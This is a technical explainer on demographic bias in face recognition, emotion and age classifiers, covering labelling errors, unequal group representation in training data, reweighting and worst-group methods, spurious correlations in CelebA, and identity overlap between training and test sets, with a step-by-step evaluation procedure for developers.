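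Datasets collected from the web also contain posed expressions, though they were meant to avoid them. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, drew 761 images from AffectNet and a similar dataset, RAF-DB, and judged 41% of them to be posed. They counted an image as posed if, for example, it showed a recognisable actor in a scene, a plain studio background or a smile without raised cheeks. The figure is rough because people can raise their cheeks in a fake smile and may not raise them in a real one.

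Testing has the same weakness. In *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026) evaluated the software for use in health care by asking healthy volunteers to make positive, negative and neutral expressions. Passing this test shows that software can recognise a deliberate smile, but it is little evidence that the software would notice that a patient is miserable.

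A recent experiment with voices shows how far the two kinds of label can diverge. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated for how calm or excited and how negative or positive the speaker sounded. They tested the models on monologues rated by both listeners and the speakers themselves. On a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model for excitement scored 0.48 against the listeners' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. A developer with only the listeners' ratings would have seen a moderately good model and had no sign that it failed to detect what speakers felt.

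Agreement between onlookers and speakers about positive and negative feelings was about 0.3. It rose to as much as 0.8 for monologues about matters of great personal significance, although a language model rated the significance and the researchers checked only a tenth of its ratings. Onlookers' labels may therefore be a fair substitute for speakers' feelings in some situations, and people selling emotion recognition would need to show that their product is used in one of those situations.

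### Emotion labels and race

Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, tested whether emotion software treats Black and white faces alike. Rhue ran 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The players are all men, athletic, similar in age and dressed alike, and they look straight at the camera.

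Rhue reports in The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test* that, on average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft scored them as three times as contemptuous. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, nearly equal smile scores of 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison 27% angry and Hayward 0.13% angry. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players even when their smiles were similar. With Microsoft, the gap appeared when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened.

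The test compares similar expressions, so it matters little that nobody knows what the players were feeling. The test can't show what caused the gap. The annotators may have labelled Black faces as angrier, or the training data may have contained too few Black faces for the model to learn from.

Khan and Stinson's 2025 audit extends the test to more groups and to models whose training data are known. They tested two models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, using photos from FairFace, and examined the faces that the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. Of the white faces given one of these labels, 23.4% were smiling, compared with 33% of the Black faces and 37.7% of the Southeast Asian faces. These shares also depend on how often each group smiles in FairFace, so they are not error rates, but they are consistent with Rhue's results. Khan and Stinson could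 not tell whether the annotators had also been biased, because only 4% of the training images they sampled showed people with the darkest skin.

The clearest evidence of biased emotion labels concerns age. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) compared faces with the same muscle movements (raised cheeks and lifted corners of the mouth) and found that annotators were more likely to call the younger faces happy. The difference varied in size between collections, and few of the people pictured were over 60. Adding older faces would not remove this kind of error if the same annotators labelled them. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023) varied the racial mix of the training data and similarly concluded that balance had some influence on accuracy for each race but was not enough to deal with annotator bias.

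### How developers can check their labels

Having several people label each recording reduces random error and shows where they disagree. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, annotators could choose one of five age bands or "unsure". At least three chose the same answer in 48.8% of cases. The paper reports a kappa of 0.44 for age, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer should calculate such figures separately for each group of people pictured. If annotators agree on the ages of white faces but not Black faces, the labels for Black faces contain more random error, which an overall kappa would not show.

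Agreement cannot expose a bias that all the annotators share. For that, the developer needs some cases with a known answer. The makers of the dataset in *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (2020) had each annotator guess the ages of some people whose exact age they knew, and fitted a correction for that annotator:

adjusted age = k × guessed age + q

An annotator who always guesses three years too high gets k = 1 and q = −3. Using one formula per annotator corrects errors the annotator makes on every face. If an annotator overestimates only Black teenagers' ages, the developer has to compare guesses with true ages within each group to find out.

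Documents can establish a person's age, but they are less reliable for gender because many countries make it hard to change the gender recorded on them. Asking the people pictured is better, as long as they can choose from more than two answers. For emotion, the best available check is to ask people how they felt at the time, although Dawel and colleagues note that their answers can be biased and that they may lack insight into their feelings.

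If no check can justify a category, the developer can drop it. Google's image service offered no gender classification when Scheuerman and colleagues ran their test. A developer can also narrow the claim, for example by labelling faces "smiling" instead of "happy". Khan and Stinson recommend presenting expression software as a way to detect signals people intend to send. That description would suit a camera that waits for everyone to smile, but it would rule out selling the same software to employers or the police as an anger detector. EU law already restricts this type of use.

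## Training the model and correcting for unequal representation

Once the photos have labels, the developer trains a model on them. The training software searches for the parameters that give the lowest average error across all the photos, so a group with few photos has little influence on the result. In experiments since 2018, giving every group the same number of examples has often narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups but seldom closed it.

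### How training minimises average error

Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained sex classifiers in a typical way. They took a network that had already learned to recognise everyday objects, froze most of its parameters and added a new final part, which they trained on labelled faces. The software went through the training photos 30 times, in batches of 64. For each batch, such software takes four steps:

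1. The network gives each photo a probability, such as 0.9 that the face is a woman's.
2. The software calculates a loss for each photo, which is low if the network gave the correct category a high probability. The usual formula is loss = −ln(p), where p is that probability. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11; if p is 0.1, it is 2.30.
3. The software averages the losses over the batch.
4. It calculates which way to change each parameter to lower this average, and changes each one slightly in that direction.

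Over the whole collection, the quantity that training minimises is a sum over groups:

average loss = sum of (group's share of the examples × group's average loss)

If 90% of the training examples come from group A and 10% from group B, the average loss over all examples is 0.9 × A's average loss + 0.1 × B's average loss. A change to the parameters that lowers A's average loss by 0.01 reduces the overall average even if it raises B's by 0.08, because 0.9 × 0.01 is more than 0.1 × 0.08.

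A very small group is also missing from many batches. If 2% of the photos show members of the group, a batch of 64 contains 1.3 such photos on average, and about 27% of batches contain none (0.98^64 ≈ 0.27). Going through the collection 30 times repeats the group's photos without adding new faces.

### Two groups and one cut

Suppose an age check reduces each face to one measurement and answers "over 18" when the measurement is above a cut. In group A, the measurement centres on 0 for under-18s and on 2 for adults. People in group B look older at the same age, so their centres are 1 and 3. Within each class the measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group are adults. For a cut c, a group's average error is:

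error = ½ × (share of under-18s above c) + ½ × (share of adults below c)

| Cut | A: false positives | A: false negatives | B: false positives | B: false negatives | Average error, A | Average error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08, the best single cut if 90% of examples are from A | 14% | 18% | 47% | 3% | 15.9% | 24.8% |
| 1.5, the best single cut if shares are equal | 7% | 31% | 31% | 7% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
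| 1 for A and 2 for B | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

With the unequal collection, the cutoff is almost exactly the best one for A alone, and nearly half of B's children pass as adults. Equal shares give the groups the same average error but different kinds of error. The check still passes 31% of B's children, compared with 7% of A's, and it now turns away 31% of A's adults.

The equal cut also makes more mistakes overall if 90% of users belong to A. Out of 100,000 people, it makes about 2,500 more mistakes on members of A and about 600 fewer on members of B. Using a separate threshold for each group avoids this conflict but raises other problems, discussed in the section on thresholds.

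A real network uses many measurements of a face and can often detect signs of the person's group from them. It can then learn something close to a separate cut for each group without group labels. But it needs enough examples from B to learn where B's cut should be, so adding photos of B can help even without removing photos of A.

### What happens when the mix changes

Most of the controlled experiments concern face recognition. In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) built a test set, RFW, of difficult pairs of photos from four groups labelled Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African. They trained the same network on two collections, one about 85% white and the other balanced, with some 3,500 celebrities from each group. Training on the balanced collection instead of the mostly white one raised accuracy from 84.0% to 90.6% on Asian faces, from 84.9% to 91.0% on African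 faces and from 92.2% to 93.9% on white faces.

The accuracy gap between white and Asian faces shrank from 8.2 points to 3.3. Something besides balance must have helped, because accuracy on white faces also improved, even though the balanced collection contained far fewer of them. The balanced collection also included more people overall, 14,000 compared with 10,000 in the other.

A follow-up removed this problem by keeping the size of the training set fixed. In *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Deng (2019) drew training sets of 12,000 celebrities from a larger collection, BUPT-Globalface. As they raised the white share from 40% to 70% and cut each other group's share from 20% to 10%, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.7% on white faces and fell 1.2 points, from 84.2% to 83.0%, on African faces. The mix evidently matters, but it accounted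 for only a small part of the difference here, since the gap was already 5.5 points in the most even of these mixes.

Researchers have also tested whether too few photos of women explain why face recognition is usually less accurate for them. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that many people simply assumed they do. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained networks on five mixes of men and women, each with the same total number of people and images. The table shows their results for white people in the MORPH image collection, using the best of their training methods and the better of their two training sets. Each percentage is the share of same-person image pairs that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people.

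| Women's share of the training data | Men | Women | Men's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 |

With this method and training set, the gap was smallest at 75% women on all four test collections. According to the paper's abstract, training on more men minimises the gap, but according to its tables and conclusion, training on more women does. Training only on women did not reliably help women either. Across all the methods, training sets and tests, it gave the best result for women in 6 of 24 cases, whereas training only on men gave the best result for men in 20 of 24. Each of the study's 42 set-ups was trained only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

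The results of a similar experiment on race could more easily be due to chance. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) compared training sets with 89 different racial mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photos per person. When the four racial groups had equal shares, the average accuracy on RFW was 74.8% and the variance between the groups' accuracies was 13.5. With 30% African faces and equal shares of the others, the average was the same but the variance fell to 8.2. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.0% on African faces and fell from 80.7% to 79.3% on white faces.

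Gwilliam and colleagues conclude that a skewed collection can be fairer than a balanced one. However, their tables show that replacing about 80 African people, under 2% of the collection, with Indian people raised the variance from 8.2 to 12.2. Such a small change is unlikely to have so large an effect, so another developer could not rely on the 30% figure.

They also trained networks on a single group, with five runs each. The network trained only on Asian faces did worse on Asian test pairs (71.8% correct) than those trained only on African faces (75.0%) or only on white faces (76.4%). One possible reason is that faces filled more of the frame in the Asian training photos than in the test photos, which made the training photos a poor match for the test even though they showed the right group.

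In the newest comparison, balanced training data did not consistently make error rates more equal across groups. For *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a balanced collection and on a larger unbalanced one. They measured inequality in false match rates between groups on a scale where 0 means every group has the same rate. On one test set, inequality was 0.44 with the balanced collection and 0.82 with the unbalanced one. On RFW, it was 0.64 with both. They also warn that most studies choose the best threshold for each group separately, which makes the groups look more equal than they would be in use, where one threshold usually applies to everybody.

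There is less evidence for classifiers, but it suggests that the training data can matter a great deal. The survey by Drozdowski and colleagues lists a study which found that the composition of the data had a large effect on the accuracy of age estimation. Bahiru and colleagues trained one sex classifier separately on UTKFace, FairFace and BalancedFace, a new collection that they designed to even out 189 combinations of age, race and sex. The classifier correctly labelled 55.0% of Black women when trained on UTKFace, 65.0% when trained on FairFace and 72.1% when trained on BalancedFace.

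Over the same three collections, the figure for Black men fell from 92.5% to 75.8% and then to 73.5%. The average of the two sexes was about 74% with UTKFace and 73% with BalancedFace. Most of the change was therefore a shift of errors from women to men, as happens when a cut moves in the two-group example. The comparison is also rough, because it seems each classifier was tested on photos from its own collection.

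### Algorithms developed in China

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms for NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They found that false match rates were generally high for East Asian, West African and East African people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. However, a number of algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. Many people read this pattern as evidence about training data.

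Wang and colleagues found something similar when they tested four commercial services on RFW. Microsoft's was right for 87.6% of white pairs and 79.7% of Asian pairs, and Amazon's for 90.5% and 84.9%. Of the two Chinese services, Baidu's did slightly better on Asian pairs (90.3%) than on white pairs (89.1%), while Face++ did slightly better on white pairs. Baidu's was right for only 78.0% of African pairs.

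A Chinese company probably trains on more Chinese faces than an American one, which would explain the pattern. But a company's location is only a rough guide to its training data. Chinese developers may also have tested more on local users, or designed their networks and training methods around the mistakes those users reported. Nobody changed the training data while holding everything else constant, so the pattern suggests but does not prove that training data is the cause.

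### Other causes of unequal accuracy

Lighting and image quality are the best-supported alternative explanation. Wang and Deng trained two recognition networks on a balanced collection and then added blur and noise to the test photos. Accuracy fell for both African and white faces, and the gap between them widened as the photos got worse. NIST's results are consistent with this. In police mugshots, which photographers take with equipment meant to photograph people of every race well, African American and white people had the lowest false non-match rates. In lower-quality photos from border crossings, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. If a camera records dark skin with little detail, training on more of its photos will not restore that detail.

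Hair, expression and the angle of the head could explain some of the accuracy gap between men and women. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) compared only faces with neutral expressions, then only those looking almost level, and then only those whose foreheads were not partly hidden by hair or a hat. Accuracy was still lower for women each time. Long hair can also cover the cheeks and jaw, so less of a woman's face may be visible than of a man's even when the forehead is clear.

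The same study found that photos of two different women tended to get higher similarity scores than photos of two different men. Women's faces may vary less, or networks may have learned less about how they vary. Wang and Deng found that in networks trained on a mostly white collection, each Asian person's nearest neighbour was closer than each white person's, which could also have either explanation. Such similarity matters less to a classifier because it never compares two people.

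A classifier can also be less accurate for one group because its categories overlap more in that group. In the example above, the two classes were two standard deviations apart. If they were only one apart, the best possible cut would still be wrong for 31% of the group, however many examples the developer collected. Male and female faces may overlap more among babies. Even with BalancedFace, which added faces of children aged two and under, Bahiru and colleagues' classifier was right about sex for only 68% of that age group.

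### Remedies during training

A developer who cannot collect more photos can still change how much each photo counts. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026), which deals with software that estimates where a person is looking, describes three ways to do it. Oversampling copies randomly chosen photos of the smaller groups until all groups are equal in number. Resampling makes the software draw those photos more often. Reweighting leaves the photos alone and multiplies their losses. Linghu and colleagues use this weight:

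weight of a photo = all photos ÷ (number of groups × photos of that person's group)

If a training set has 9,000 photos of group A and 1,000 of group B, each photo of A gets a weight of 10,000 ÷ (2 × 9,000) = 0.56, and each photo of B gets 10,000 ÷ (2 × 1,000) = 5. Both groups then contribute equally to the total loss. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), on facial expression recognition, weights photos by age group and expression together, so photos of sad older people, for example, get a larger weight if they are rare.

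These methods take little computing time, but they can't add information. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) counted the training photos in FairFace by race, age and sex together. It found 2,972 photos of white women in their twenties and 22 of Middle Eastern women over 70. To balance these two groups, a developer would have to use each of the 22 photos about 135 times. The model might then overfit to those faces, and a wrong label on any of them would also count 135 times.

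Discarding photos of the larger groups avoids the repetition but wastes data. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer removed men from their training sets until the sexes were equally represented. With their best method and training set, this lowered accuracy for women on three of the four tests, but with a weaker method it raised accuracy for both sexes. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that developers should choose more carefully whom to drop. It places people on continuous demographic scales rather than in fixed groups, and reports better results than dropping people at random.

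Other remedies change the loss. Many recognition networks train with a margin, which requires the network to score the correct person higher than anyone else by a set amount. Wang and Deng kept this margin fixed for white faces and let a second program adjust it for each of the other groups during training. They tried the method on BUPT-Globalface, which has 2 million images in roughly the world's racial proportions, and on BUPT-Balancedface, which has 1.3 million images and equal numbers of people from each racial group. The table shows accuracy on RFW.

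| Training set and method | White | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globalface, ordinary loss | 95.6% | 92.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Balancedface, ordinary loss | 94.2% | 92.8% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Globalface, adjusted margins | 94.5% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| Balancedface, adjusted margins | 94.3% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 94.5% |

The adjusted margins helped the three other groups more than balancing did. With a stronger ordinary loss, the improvement was much smaller, about one point for Asian and African faces on the balanced set. Setting the margins only by the number of photos in each group worked less well, particularly for Asian faces, which is further evidence that unequal photo numbers are not the only problem.

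Linghu and colleagues' method trains the network to separate each face from the ten most similar faces of other people in the same group. On the unbalanced collection, it reduced inequality in false match rates on RFW from 0.64 to 0.46, while accuracy stayed about the same and training time changed by less than 1%. Several different methods have identical inequality scores on RFW, which suggests that the scores depend on a handful of false matches, so the exact figures need caution. A competing method called MixFairFace also scored well on RFW, but on a large general benchmark it accepted only 73% of same-person pairs, compared with 91% for the ordinary network. Using a larger network raised overall accuracy, but in the ordinary version it also made false match rates more unequal on all three test sets.

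All these group-based methods require a group label for everyone in the training data. The largest face collections have no reliable group labels, and guessed labels introduce the errors described in the previous section. Wang and Deng based their groups partly on celebrities' listed nationality and partly on race estimates from Face++.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on photos more like those it will be used on. It can work very well when those photos have correct labels, as it did for the sex classifier that Dong and colleagues fine-tuned on photos from the collection they tested it on. However, it requires collecting and labelling suitable photos for every place where the classifier will be used.

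Some methods don't need those labels. Wang and colleagues adapted a recognition network trained on white faces, using about 50,000 unlabelled photos from one other group at a time. The software first grouped photos that seemed to show the same person, then trained the network on those groups. The best version raised accuracy on African faces from 85.1% to 91.4%. They did not report whether the adapted networks became less accurate on white faces.

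If a developer can collect more photos, the best people to photograph depend on the task. Gwilliam and colleagues found that a recognition network usually gained more from five extra photos of each person already in the collection than from the same number of photos of new people. This may not hold for a classifier. An age estimator, for example, has to learn how age shows in many different faces, and extra photos of one person add little to that.

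### Equality by making one group worse off

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that methods for equalising error rates often level down, making the system worse for the better-served group, or even for everyone, without helping the badly served group. They propose levelling up instead, by setting a minimum standard of performance and improving the system for each group that falls below it.

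In several of the experiments above, the gap between groups narrowed mainly because results got worse for the group that had done better. On a difficult test set of web photos, raising women's share of the training data from 50% to 75% cut the gap between men and women from 24.6 to 14.0 points for Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer's best method. But the share of same-person pairs accepted also fell, from 51.7% to 38.2% for men and from 27.2% to 24.2% for women. With the stronger loss, Wang and Deng's network had a narrower racial gap when trained on Balancedface than on Globalface, mainly because it was worse on white faces. It was also about a point worse on Indian and Asian faces and only 0.1 points better on African ones. Balancedface is the smaller collection, which may explain some of the lower accuracy.

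Defenders of equal error rates can reply that many changes do help the worse-served group, and that the better-served group's old results depended partly on treating the other group worse. In the two-group example, A has a low error rate because the developer put the cut where it suited A. Moving the cut to 1.5 hurts A's adults, but of every 100 children in B, 16 who used to pass as adults no longer do. Counting only total errors would always favour the larger group, and if a child who passes as an adult loses legal protection, the two kinds of error aren't equally serious.

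A rule against accuracy gaps between groups may also push developers to improve their systems. A regulator can measure a gap more easily than it can tell how accurate a system could have been, and a company that has to close the gap without losing customers has a reason to buy better data. However, lowering accuracy for the better-served group is usually cheaper. Bahiru and colleagues, for example, describe a training loss that adds a penalty proportional to the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. Training can reduce that penalty by improving results for the worst-served group or by worsening them for the best-served group, and only the rest of the loss discourages the latter.

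It also isn't always clear which group a system serves better. NIST points out that a person benefits when a search for passport fraud fails to recognise them. If a system exists to find people for deportation or surveillance, higher accuracy for a group may not benefit that group, and making the system equally inaccurate for everyone could be a reasonable aim. This argument doesn't apply to an age check, where an adult gains nothing when another adult is rejected.

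The objection is therefore strongest against changes that leave nobody better off, and much weaker when one group's loss allows another to gain. Dong and colleagues' results show that even this trade may be avoidable. When their classifier labelled the FairFace photos itself and they forced equal numbers of "men" and "women" into each round, accuracy on women rose from 48.6% to 77.3% and accuracy on men fell from 97.9% to 82.4%. With human labels and photos from the test collection, the same classifier reached 96.2% for both. A developer who reports only that the gap has closed could have used either method, so a buyer should ask for each group's error rates before and after the correction.

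## Detecting overfitting before anyone is classified

An overfitted model makes few mistakes on its training photos and many more on new faces. A simple subtraction measures the gap:

gap = error rate on new people − error rate on training examples

If a model is wrong about 1% of its training faces and 6% of new faces, the gap is 5 percentage points. This overall gap can hide a much wider one for a small group, so the developer should calculate it for each group separately.

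Small groups often have the widest gaps. During training, a network can learn to classify a photo correctly by using a feature that also holds for new people, or by fitting details peculiar to that photo, which researchers call memorising. If a group has 70,000 photos, learning a feature that its members share lowers the loss on many photos at once. A large network has enough parameters to memorise every photo of a group with only 1,000, but those details are little help in classifying new members of the group.

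### A hair-colour classifier that relied on sex

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard network to tell whether the celebrities in CelebA were blond. About 24% of the women in the training photos are blond, but only 2% of the men. *ExMap* (2024) lists the size of each group in the official split:

| Group | Training photos | Share of training photos | Test photos |
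|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Sex is a shortcut feature here (also called a spurious correlation), meaning it correlates with the category in the training data but doesn't define it. In this collection, a male face is strong evidence that someone is not blond, so using it lowers the average loss. The shortcut is wrong for only 1,387 blond men, and the network can memorise those.

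After 50 passes through the training photos, the network classified at least 99.9% of them correctly in every group. On the test photos, its average accuracy was 94.8%, but it classified only 74 of the 180 blond men correctly (41.1%). The 106 errors on blond men lowered the average accuracy by half a percentage point.

The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions. One common form adds a penalty to the loss:

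total loss = average loss + λ × (sum of the squared parameters)

A larger λ makes it harder for the network to memorise photos. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. They also tried early stopping, ending training after a single pass through the data. They combined each version with a method that minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, instead of the average loss.

| Regularisation | Loss minimised | Average accuracy, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
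|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Standard | Worst group | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | Average | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Strong penalty | Worst group | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| One pass | Average | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| One pass | Worst group | 91.8% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

The strong penalty alone nearly closed the gap for the worst group, but only because the network did badly on its training photos too. It could no longer memorise the blond men, and it still used the shortcut. Changing only the loss didn't help either, because every group's training loss was already close to zero. The two changes together raised accuracy for the worst group from 41.1% to 86.7%. Average accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is about 260 more mistakes on the test set.

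Shortcuts also affect age classifiers, whose mistakes can do more harm than mistakes about hair colour. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes a classifier that sorted CelebA faces into "old" and "young". Women made up 39.5% of the old faces but 55.0% of the mistakes on old faces. Men made up 31.6% of the young faces but 57.1% of the mistakes on young faces. These shares imply that the classifier called old women young almost twice as often as old men. They also imply that it called young men old almost three times as often as young women, so an age check with the same fault would let more boys through than girls.

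### What later experiments found

Larger networks can make the problem worse. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes on the same hair-colour task, weighting the photos so that each group counted equally. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test photos in its worst group. The largest networks misclassified over 60%, although their average accuracy was better. In simulations, larger networks no longer did worse on the worst group when the groups were the same size. Discarding photos of the larger groups also helped. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it.

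How a developer chooses the final model may matter more than special training methods. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of settings for each of several methods and kept the version of each that was most accurate on the worst group in a separate set of photos. On CelebA, ordinary training then reached 79.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 85.6% for cutting all groups to the same size and 86.9% for minimising the worst group's loss. When they instead chose the version with the best average accuracy, ordinary training's accuracy on the worst group fell by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets.

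The 79.7% is hard to compare with the earlier experiment. In one search, Sagawa and colleagues also chose the version that did best on its worst group, but they tried fewer settings, and ordinary training reached only 47.8%. The failure on blond men evidently depends a good deal on technical settings, so another developer can't predict its size from either paper.

The largest comparison, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The methods helped with some kinds of mismatch between training and use but not others. Real datasets often lack group labels, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out, so some newer methods try to find the exceptions to a shortcut without them. For example, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) builds on a theory that networks learn typical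 and exceptional examples at different speeds.

Checking for one known shortcut can miss others. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) examined seven traits that might act as shortcuts for hair colour in CelebA, including lipstick, heavy makeup, pale skin and the absence of a beard, and found that accuracy differed between the groups these traits define.

### How a test can hide overfitting

A face recognition test can reveal memorising only if the people in it were not in the training data, but often they were. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compared the LFW test photos with MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that many developers train on. Software picked the two most similar training photos for each of 12,000 test photos, and annotators checked all 24,000 pairs. They found that 2,009 of the people in the test (46.93%) were also in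 the training set, and that 384 test photos had an identical or nearly identical copy there.

Wu and colleagues then trained six recognition methods twice, once with the overlapping people and once with the same number of other people. They report that the overlap raised accuracy by between 0.04 points on LFW and 1.01 points on a harder version with masks drawn over the faces. However, the row labelled as the average of all six methods mostly repeats one method's figures. Averaging all six gives almost no difference on LFW, 0.63 points on the masked faces and 1.02 points on faces with added noise. Even these small effects matter when researchers rank methods, because the best and worst of the six differed by only 0.17 points on the usual tests.

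The effect can be much larger at the strict thresholds that real recognition systems use. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) tested a network on faces from another version of MS-Celeb-1M. The network had been trained on WebFace42M, a collection of 42 million photos, and about 89% of the people in the test also appeared to be in the training data. The table shows the false non-match rate before and after the researchers removed those people and merged duplicate identities.

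| False match rate | Everyone in the test | Without the overlapping people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 |

The threshold is part of the explanation. Training lowers the similarity scores between different people in the training data, especially those who look most alike. If the test contains the same people, a threshold of 0.34 seems enough to limit false matches to one in a million, and few genuine pairs score below it. With new people, the threshold has to be 0.53. Removing the same number of people from the test at random made almost no difference, so the smaller test wasn't the cause. But the people missing from WebFace42M may also have had more difficult photos, which would exaggerate the effect.

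Age estimation has the same weakness. The MORPH collection contains several photos of many people, often taken at the same age. If a developer splits the photos at random between training and testing, a network can memorise a person's age from one photo and reproduce it for another instead of estimating it. Paplhám and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, surveyed papers that used MORPH and found that only about 10% kept all of each person's photos in the same part of the data. Published errors had fallen steadily for a decade. When Paplhám and Franc compared leading methods on new people, using the same network and pretraining on a large set of images, none was significantly better than an ordinary loss function.

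They suggest that some of the published progress came from tuning methods to the test set. Suppose a developer tries 20 models, each right for 90% of people, and keeps the one with the best test score. If their errors are independent, luck alone will raise the best score to about 90.4% on a test the size of CelebA's, and to about 94% in a group with only 180 test photos. Real models tend to fail on the same photos, which makes the effect smaller, but it is still largest for small groups. According to *HSFM* (2026), the blond task remains a standard benchmark, so researchers have been comparing methods on the same 180 blond men for years.

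A test may have the same skew as the training data. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of both the training photos and the test photos. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a simplified model that relying on a shortcut can improve the test score in this situation. The developer then sees a better average score and has no reason to suspect a problem.

### A procedure for developers

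The following steps deal with these problems in the order a developer would meet them. They require a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for the final measurement.

1. Split the data by person, not by image. This prevents a model from getting credit for recognising someone, and it also keeps most near-duplicates out of the test. Names and folders aren't enough to go by, since Wu and colleagues found Arnold Schwarzenegger in three different folders of MS1MV2, as three different people. The developer should therefore also search for matching faces across the sets, with a recognition network trained on other data. Dai and colleagues set the cut-off for such a search by looking up 4,000 training faces with each person's own entry hidden. Any match they found had to be a false one, so they could choose a cut-off that wrongly flags only 0.1%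 of people. The search will miss overlap with the data behind a downloaded model if the developer can't get hold of that data. Published clean-ups also leave people behind. The makers of WebFace42M said they had removed everyone in the IJB-C test set, but Dai and colleagues estimate that about 10% of its people remained.

2. Hold back a whole collection from another source, and one from another country. *A Flatter Loss for Bias Mitigation in Cross-dataset Facial Age Estimation* (2020) recommends testing on new people from a different dataset, because photos from one dataset share their shooting conditions. This shows whether a model has fitted the cameras, lighting or population of its training set. In Paplhám and Franc's experiments, a model trained on MORPH had an average error of 2.81 years on new people from MORPH and 9.66 years on AgeDB. Overfitting to one source doesn't explain all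 of that difference, because even a model trained on AgeDB had an error of 5.81 years there. The outside collection may also share a skew with the training data. Two sets of celebrity photos from different countries could both contain very few older women. And photos taken today can't show how much accuracy the model will lose as time passes.

3. Choose the stopping point by the worst group as well as the average. After each pass through the training data, the developer measures both on the validation set and keeps the version with the best result for the worst group, provided that its average is acceptable. This catches a model whose average is still improving while a small group does worse. It requires group labels for the validation set, though not necessarily for the much larger training set. Without any group labels, Yang and colleagues found that choosing by the worst category (here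 "blond" or "not blond") works surprisingly well. Neither method protects a group that nobody thought to label, unless its members happen to overlap with one that does badly. With only 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set, luck can also decide which version wins.

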